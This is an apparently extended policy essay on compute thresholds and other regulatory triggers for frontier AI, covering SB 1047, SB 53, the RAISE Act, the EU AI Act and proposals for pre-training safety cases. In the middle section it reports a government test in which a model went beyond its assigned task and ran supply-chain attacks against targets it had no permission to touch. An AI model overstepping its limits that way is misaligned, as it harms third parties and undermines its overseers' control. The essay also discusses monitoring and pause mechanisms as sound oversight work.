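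These are serious harms, and a state has good reason to act against them. The FBI figure Puri quotes, $2.9 billion, is the total lost to business email fraud in 2023. Most of that fraud needed no AI, and the bill counted only harms caused or materially enabled by a particular covered model. The Brexit case is also weaker evidence of grave harm than it seems. Puri says only that the campaign is "thought to have influenced" the vote, and it would be very hard to prove that 65,000 posts decided a referendum.

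The simulations also measured only production. Puri assumed that a small model's emails would be convincing enough, which he says nobody has fully proved. He cites experiments that support the assumption. In one, language models with as few as seven billion weights were more persuasive on politics than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. Persuasive writing seems to be one of the abilities that improve least with model size. None of Puri's campaigns required anything like finding an unknown flaw in a power grid's software, which is a very different task.

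Puri also thinks governments could not simply lower their limits on computing to reach small models. Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins, a routine academic task, took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. With the same amount, an attacker could have produced hundreds of millions of fake posts or images. A limit low enough to stop the attacker would therefore also block ordinary research. Puri's comparison concerns the computing needed to run models, as in export controls on chips, whereas SB 1047's threshold concerned training. The objection still applies in part, because thousands of people train or adapt models of this size and almost none of them are planning a fraud.

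Small general models therefore support Newsom's premise less than the biology models do, at least if "dangerous" means what it does in the bill. They support a broader complaint, which Lofgren also made, that the bill ignored harms people were already suffering.

### Old abilities at a lower price

In the third case, smaller models become dangerous by catching up with larger ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^27 operations and finds that it can take down a power grid. Nobody can train a model that capable with 10^26 operations at the time, but a few years later somebody probably can.

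Part of the reason is what researchers call algorithmic progress: better model designs, better training methods and better data, all of which reduce the computing needed for a given result. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then the time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = log 10 ÷ log r

Estimates of *r* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a different method, putting many tests on a single scale of ability, and suggests a fall of about sixfold a year. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figure, but only as a possibility.

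| Fall in computing needed, per year | Time to fall by half | Time to fall tenfold | Time to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Even the most careful of these estimates is imprecise. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so a tenfold reduction in the compute needed could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years. They measured how well models predict text, while the other two estimates relied on general tests of ability. No one knows whether the compute needed for skill at hacking or biology falls at the same pace. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Matching a result is easier than being the first to achieve it, so a rate for catching up should be higher than a rate for progress at the frontier.

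The second column matters most for SB 1047. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, developers could have reproduced it below the bill's threshold once the computing power required had halved, which takes eight months on the slowest estimate and two on the fastest. If it first appeared at 10^27, models with that ability would have remained above the threshold for about seven months to two years. The state agency could have lowered the threshold, but not the $100 million cost test.

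Distillation is one way to catch up quickly. A developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The weaker model learns to imitate the stronger one without repeating most of the work that produced it. The method doesn't transfer everything, and it works best for the kinds of question the developer asked.

SB 1047 did not deal well with distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The bill's definition of a derivative covered copies of a covered model, but a distilled model contains none of the original's weights. If its own training took less than 10^26 operations, it would have been neither a derivative nor a covered model, however much computing had gone into its teacher. The teacher's developer might still have had to take reasonable care to prevent distillation, for example by watching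 for customers who sent millions of systematic questions, but no such precaution is possible when the teacher's weights are open.

Leading companies have also found ways to improve their own models without using more training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released earlier that year. OpenAI had used a smaller initial training run for GPT-5 and put more effort into later stages, such as reinforcement learning. If so, a law that ranks models by training compute would rank GPT-5 below the weaker model. But OpenAI has not published either figure, and Epoch's comparison does not place GPT-5 below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch also expected the pattern to be temporary, since companies that find a more efficient method usually go on to apply it at a larger scale.

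### How far behind open-weight models are

Catching up matters more when the trailing model is open-weight, because its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind.

Scores from 2026 suggest that open-weight models are still considerably behind the leading models. Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. Xiaomi released an open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the same month and reported an index score of 46.3, slightly ahead of the other leading open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The difference of about 12 points between Opus 5.5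 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro can't be converted directly into months, and the gap in a dangerous skill may be larger or smaller than the gap in general scores.

Open-weight models can also be large. If one of these developers had used more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train a model, SB 1047's text would have covered it like any other, but California would have struggled to enforce the law against a company in Beijing.

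Even a lag of a few months can be useful. If the first company to build a model that is very good at finding software flaws keeps it private for three months, it can warn the makers of the software and give them time to fix the worst flaws before anyone can download a similar model. This depends on the company knowing what its model can do, which the bill's testing and reporting duties were meant to ensure. A three-month lag helps less with biological threats, because a new vaccine takes far longer than that to develop, test and distribute.

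### The most serious abilities measured so far

The strongest evidence against Newsom's premise comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework has two levels for models with dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Both were among the most advanced models in the world when OpenAI classified them.

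The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested Astra, giving a pre-release version a task in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went beyond its task and completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organizations install) against targets it had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3% of runs. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

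This experiment harmed no real organization, and the public version of Astra has the filters that the Institute's version lacked. But of all the evidence in this debate, the experiment comes closest to the harm SB 1047 listed from a model acting with little human oversight. The real attack on Hugging Face in July also came from OpenAI's newest models. Nobody has reported anything similar from a model with 30 billion weights.

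Large general models have also made progress in biology, the field where the case that narrow models can be dangerous is strongest. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5, a leading general model, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

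Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the training compute of these models, so nobody outside the companies can confirm that they took more than 10^26 operations. The models are probably large, given what the companies spend, but a company might have reached the same abilities with a smaller training run and better methods, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. The results therefore show that the abilities appeared first at the leading developers, but not necessarily in models above a particular size.

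The other limit is that testing has focused on the largest models, so dangers are more likely to be found there. The leading companies test every major model for biological and cyber abilities, and the UK's institute concentrates on the same models. Almost no one has run comparable tests on narrow biology models, as the 2.3% in Epoch's survey shows. A few of RAND's 13 Red tools may be more dangerous than anyone has measured. Until somebody tests them as thoroughly as Astra, the claim that they are as dangerous as the largest models will remain possible but unproven, much as it was when Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

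## What else could trigger a duty before training

Tests like the UK institute's need at least a partly trained model, so a duty that begins before training has to depend on something the developer knows earlier. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". They wrote the report for the working group that Newsom convened after the veto. It takes no position on any particular bill, but its fifth chapter covers how to choose a trigger.

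### When a developer can know that it is covered

The chapter sorts possible triggers into four families.

| Family | Example | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Revenue or number of employees | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute or money spent on computing | Before training, as an estimate |
| Model | Score on a test of hacking skill | Once there is a model to test |
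| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

All four triggers have precedents outside AI. For example, American limits on lead in children's products depend on a laboratory test of the product, and the European Union's strictest rules for online platforms apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer has longer to prepare if it learns early that a law covers it. They add that it is hard to require a precaution at a stage that has already passed. For example, a company cannot follow rules on choosing its training data if it finds out after release that they applied.

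A trigger also has to be something that outsiders can check. If companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't. According to the report, this happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and an outsider can repeat a test if the company gives access to the model. Training compute is harder to check, because someone has to monitor the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds all rely on the developer's own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

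A law could partly avoid the timing problem by using tests of a company's existing model to trigger duties for its next one. For example, a law could have required a company that had classed a model as Critical in cybersecurity, as OpenAI did with Astra, to have a working shutdown capability before training a successor. The same rule could apply to a university laboratory whose last biology tool had worried expert reviewers. But it would not cover a developer's first dangerous model, and it would give companies a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

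### What the California Report concluded about compute

The report concludes that cost-level thresholds such as training compute "should not be used alone", and that if governments use compute at all, it "may function best when used as an initial filter" to find developers who deserve a closer look.

It lists three advantages of using compute: there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, developers can estimate it in advance, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. The disadvantages are that different kinds of model use vastly different amounts, better methods keep reducing the amount needed, and the figure doesn't show how people will obtain or use the model. Distillation and synthetic training data also make compute harder to count.

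Bommasani and colleagues thought that money spent and dataset size were difficult to compare across developers, so compute might still be the best of the cost measures. Their objection to using money spent is a mild criticism of SB 1047's cost test. Their report describes the bill as using only the $100 million figure, although the bill also required 10^26 operations.

The authors were more sceptical of triggers based on the company. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, showed that a small organization can build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. A threshold based on company size could also cover a large retailer that was only experimenting with AI. The authors called test results and observed impact "promising" because they come closest to the harms a law is meant to prevent, but saw no agreement yet on which tests to trust. Impact may also be hard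 to measure for an open-weight model, since its developer may not know who uses it.

The report's default advice is to match the trigger to the law's purpose. This partly supports Newsom's call for a law based on actual risks, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing.

More than 60 people and organizations commented on the March 2025 draft. Some thought compute thresholds were useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. Everyone who discussed them acknowledged that they had significant flaws, and the final version more strongly criticized using compute alone.

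### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Recent small models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a finished model with techniques that add little or nothing to its training compute. If governments used compute thresholds anyway, she wanted them to update the thresholds as the field changed and to treat compute as only one part of a broader index of risk.

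In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more limited use of compute. They agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy, but argued that it has a rare combination of advantages: it correlates with a model's abilities, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can check it. They proposed using compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, then using closer tests to help determine which precautions the developer must take.

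The two papers' positions are closer than they seem, because a filter can be useful without measuring danger accurately. In an invented example, developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them are dangerous, and eight of those ten are among the 20 largest. A filter that selects the 20 largest for testing would miss two dangerous models and include 12 harmless ones, which the tests would clear. Finding the missed two by testing the other 980 models at $1 million each would cost $980 million. If only three of the dangerous models were among the 20 largest, the filter would miss seven. Hooker's evidence about capable small models therefore weakens the case for a filter more than the existence of harmless large models does.

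The proposal is harder to apply before training because nobody can run the closer tests yet. A developer that the filter catches must take precautions without a chance to be cleared first. As with the earlier objection about unknown abilities, this requirement is easier to accept when the precaution is securing the weights than when it is an expensive procedure aimed at one particular ability.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that passing a compute threshold could prompt an audit or risk assessment before a training run starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that test results are unsuitable as the primary trigger because tests cannot account for every risk. It proposes using the results to adjust the compute threshold over time. This also deals with the timing problem, because tests of this year's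 models would set the threshold for next year's.

Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's side. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the computing used in the first phase of training as its example of a proxy that went wrong. Reinforcement learning now matters more than it did, and so does the computing used when a finished model works through a question. A law can count reinforcement learning towards the total, since the developer plans and pays for it, but it cannot count computing that customers will use later. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches an obligation to that later computing. No trigger available before training could fill this gap, because the developer does not yet know how long people will run the model on each question.

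People who agree on compute as the measure still disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would prohibit training above a specific threshold, and those thresholds range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. The strictest proposal also sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training of an existing model.

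### Three models and seven triggers

Take three hypothetical developers, with computing at $2 per chip-hour and the report's earlier assumptions about chips:

- A company with $10 billion of annual revenue plans a general model with 5×10^26 operations, at a cost of about $700 million.
- A university laboratory plans a biology model with 5×10^23 operations, at a cost of about $700,000.
- A startup with $40 million of revenue plans to distil a leading model into a smaller one. It needs 2×10^25 operations, costing about $28 million, and expects the result to come close to the leading model on most tests.

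| Trigger | General model | Biology model | Distilled model | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Caught | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| More than $100 million of computing | Caught | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Caught | Missed | Missed | Yes |
| More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological data | Missed | Caught | Missed | Yes |
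| Distilled from a model above 10^26, with more than $5 million of computing | Missed | Missed | Caught | Yes, if the developer is honest about its data |
| Dangerous score on a biology or hacking test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | No |
| At least 10,000 business users | Caught | Probably missed | Depends on sales | No |

The first three triggers give identical results. Requiring a model to meet more than one of them, as SB 1047 did with compute and cost, can exempt some developers but cannot cover any more dangerous models. To cover the other two models, a legislature has to add triggers with "or", so that meeting any one of them is enough.

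The threshold of 10^23 operations for biology comes from the revoked federal executive order. The most useful duty before training a biology model may concern its data. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. A developer has to make that choice before training, because removing the knowledge later is much harder. Securing the weights would help only if the laboratory did not intend to publish them, and a shutdown capability would do little for a model that only predicts DNA.

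A legislature could also use the training data as the trigger. For example, any developer that planned to train on the genomes of viruses that infect people might have to explain why it needed them and how it would control access. Developers know what data they plan to use before training, so the rule could cover small models trained with far fewer than 10^23 operations. It would also cover many vaccine researchers, and it would miss models that became dangerous through data nobody had thought to list.

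The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 is a precedent for a rule on distillation. It covered a model distilled from a very large one if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. It would have covered the startup, which must know whose answers it is using. But the startup could deny using them, and some text on the internet comes from AI models anyway. The clause also does not seem to have covered a model distilled from one that was itself distilled.

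Each added trigger needs duties that fit it. SB 1047's full list of duties would have been excessive for a model that cost $700,000 to train. A shorter list would have made more sense, perhaps a review of the data and a test before publication.

### Predicting a model's ability before training

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that falls between compute and test results. He wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not to pass them until people could better understand and monitor models. He expected further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

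The calculation starts with the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A lower number means better prediction. Developers cannot measure this number before training, but they can forecast it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final score from training runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Such forecasts are better at estimating how well a model will predict on average than whether it will have a particular skill, so nobody can tell from them whether a model will be able to break into a power company's computer systems.

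Davidmanheim objected that companies divide text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in brackets is −1,200 for both. One company divides the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000:

- 1,200 ÷ 1,500 = 0.80
- 1,200 ÷ 2,000 = 0.60

A limit of 0.7 would stop the second company but not the first, even though their models are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, as long as everyone used the same text.

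Other weaknesses are harder to fix. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki himself acknowledged the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A limit based on ordinary text would also miss the university's DNA model.

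OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea on 30 November. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems beyond each agreed limit. If a government enforced this, it would be a much stronger control on training than anything in SB 1047's final text. If an official also had to accept the demonstration, it would be close to a licence. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

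### What legislators chose after the veto

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total, which SB 1047 had left unclear. The law covers a developer that has trained such a model or "initiated the training", based on how much computing it has used or intends to use. Most duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

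None of the duties in SB 53 are due at the start of training. Large developers must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. A company that already has a framework will have it in place when its next training run begins, but a company training its first frontier model does not have to finish its framework before it starts. SB 53 also does not require a shutdown capability.

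OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework applies the company's risk process to models it has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use, so training alone does not appear to trigger the process.

Oddly, the revenue test also exempts some well-funded developers from SB 53's framework requirement. If a new company raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model with 5×10^26 operations before it had any customers, SB 1047 would have covered it in full. Under SB 53, it would have to report serious incidents and publish some information when it released the model, but it wouldn't need a framework. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against customary measures of company size, although they accepted that a legislature might use revenue to protect startups. Combining compute with revenue follows their advice not to use compute alone, but it narrows the law, even though the main complaint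 about compute was that it covered too little.

When he announced that he had signed SB 53, Newsom said California had shown that it could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that "this legislation strikes that balance". His office presented the law as building on the working group's recommendations. His veto message had expressed the same concern for balance, but its main objection was to SB 1047's coverage, and SB 53 does no better on that point. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, adds an exemption for companies with less revenue, and does not take into account whether people use a model for critical decisions. Neither bill covers a specialized biology model that costs $5 million, so SB 53 could give the public the same false reassurance.

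SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mostly in the burden it imposes, because it mainly requires disclosure. Newsom could reasonably hold that a rough trigger is good enough for light duties but too rough for heavy ones. That position is quite close to Heim and Koessler's, but he did not argue it in his veto message. He had also wanted a law that kept pace with the technology. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the number of operations directly, while SB 53 only requires a state department to recommend new definitions each year.

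The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act used compute and cost thresholds, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no safety duty tied to the start of training and no shutdown requirement, though large developers must register with the state.

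The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must assess and reduce those risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice can be due before training begins. The Commission can designate other models on grounds such as test results or number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. The Act is the closest existing law to the combination of triggers that Bommasani and colleagues favoured.

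| Law | Main trigger | Safety duties at the start of training? | Shutdown capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with $500 million of revenue for most duties | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue | No | No |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notice, once the developer knows it will pass the threshold | No, but the Commission can order a model off the market |

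California added two laws on auditing in September 2026, neither of which changes the table. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors before 2029.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

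OpenAI proposed a duty before training while legislators were moving away from such duties. On 28 September 2026, eight days after the incident that led to its second pause, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of structured argument, backed by evidence, that is used in aviation and nuclear power to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that it could yet match the rigour of those industries.

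The guidelines ask for evidence about how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the fullest account of the procedure:

- Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
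- Senior leaders review the case, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If a new problem undermines the safety case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

A safety case has to argue that the risks are small enough. That is a heavier burden than SB 1047 imposed, since the bill did not require a developer to show before training how large the risks were. Requiring a safety case before any training would raise the old objection that nobody can assess a model that does not exist. OpenAI's timing partly avoids this problem, because reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and can be tested. The trigger is the start or continuation of a stage of training, which the developer controls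 and cannot fail to notice.

Waiting leaves the earlier stage uncovered, including any theft of weights during it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines also exclude the use of models inside and outside the company. They still cover training, when models often act on other computers, and the incident of 20 September happened during a training run.

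In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the world would be far better off if OpenAI carried out the whole list, but that doing so would still not make a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that the guidelines listed known risks one by one. He also wanted a model's harmful attempt to count as an incident even if it was stopped, and wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto alongside the executives.

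No outsider can make OpenAI follow the guidelines. The company wrote that the documents "should be required" but did not name a law that would require them. Earlier that month it had asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, but Diario TI notes that the request did not identify a federal bill. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. It had also decided that frontier models should train without live access to the internet. A developer has to set up that precaution before the training run, and can do so without predicting what the model will learn.

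Anthropic acted voluntarily at an even earlier point. InfoCom reports that the company delayed the first phase of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

### Whether states could still impose such duties

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules on frontier AI, but the Trump administration had tried other routes. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules and must give way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, and EPIC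 disputes that the president or the commission can override state law.

The bills in Congress would treat a revived SB 1047 very differently. A June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have let states regulate the use of AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it, so California could not have imposed duties before training during that time. The draft's own rules would have covered companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan, hire auditors every six months and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, according to *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

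In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers training models above 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Under that wording, a state probably could not require a developer to publish a safety protocol, but it might still be able to require the developer to secure its model's weights and have a way to stop a training run. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a different approach, which would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. She had not published the full text.

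In June 2026, OpenAI asked for a federal law modelled on Illinois's SB 315 that would replace state laws on the same risks, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Federal experts would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safeguards, but could not block a release.

The argument about preemption was still unresolved on 1 December, when Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, and Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for technology companies, debated it in Washington. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers said the industry wanted one consistent national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).
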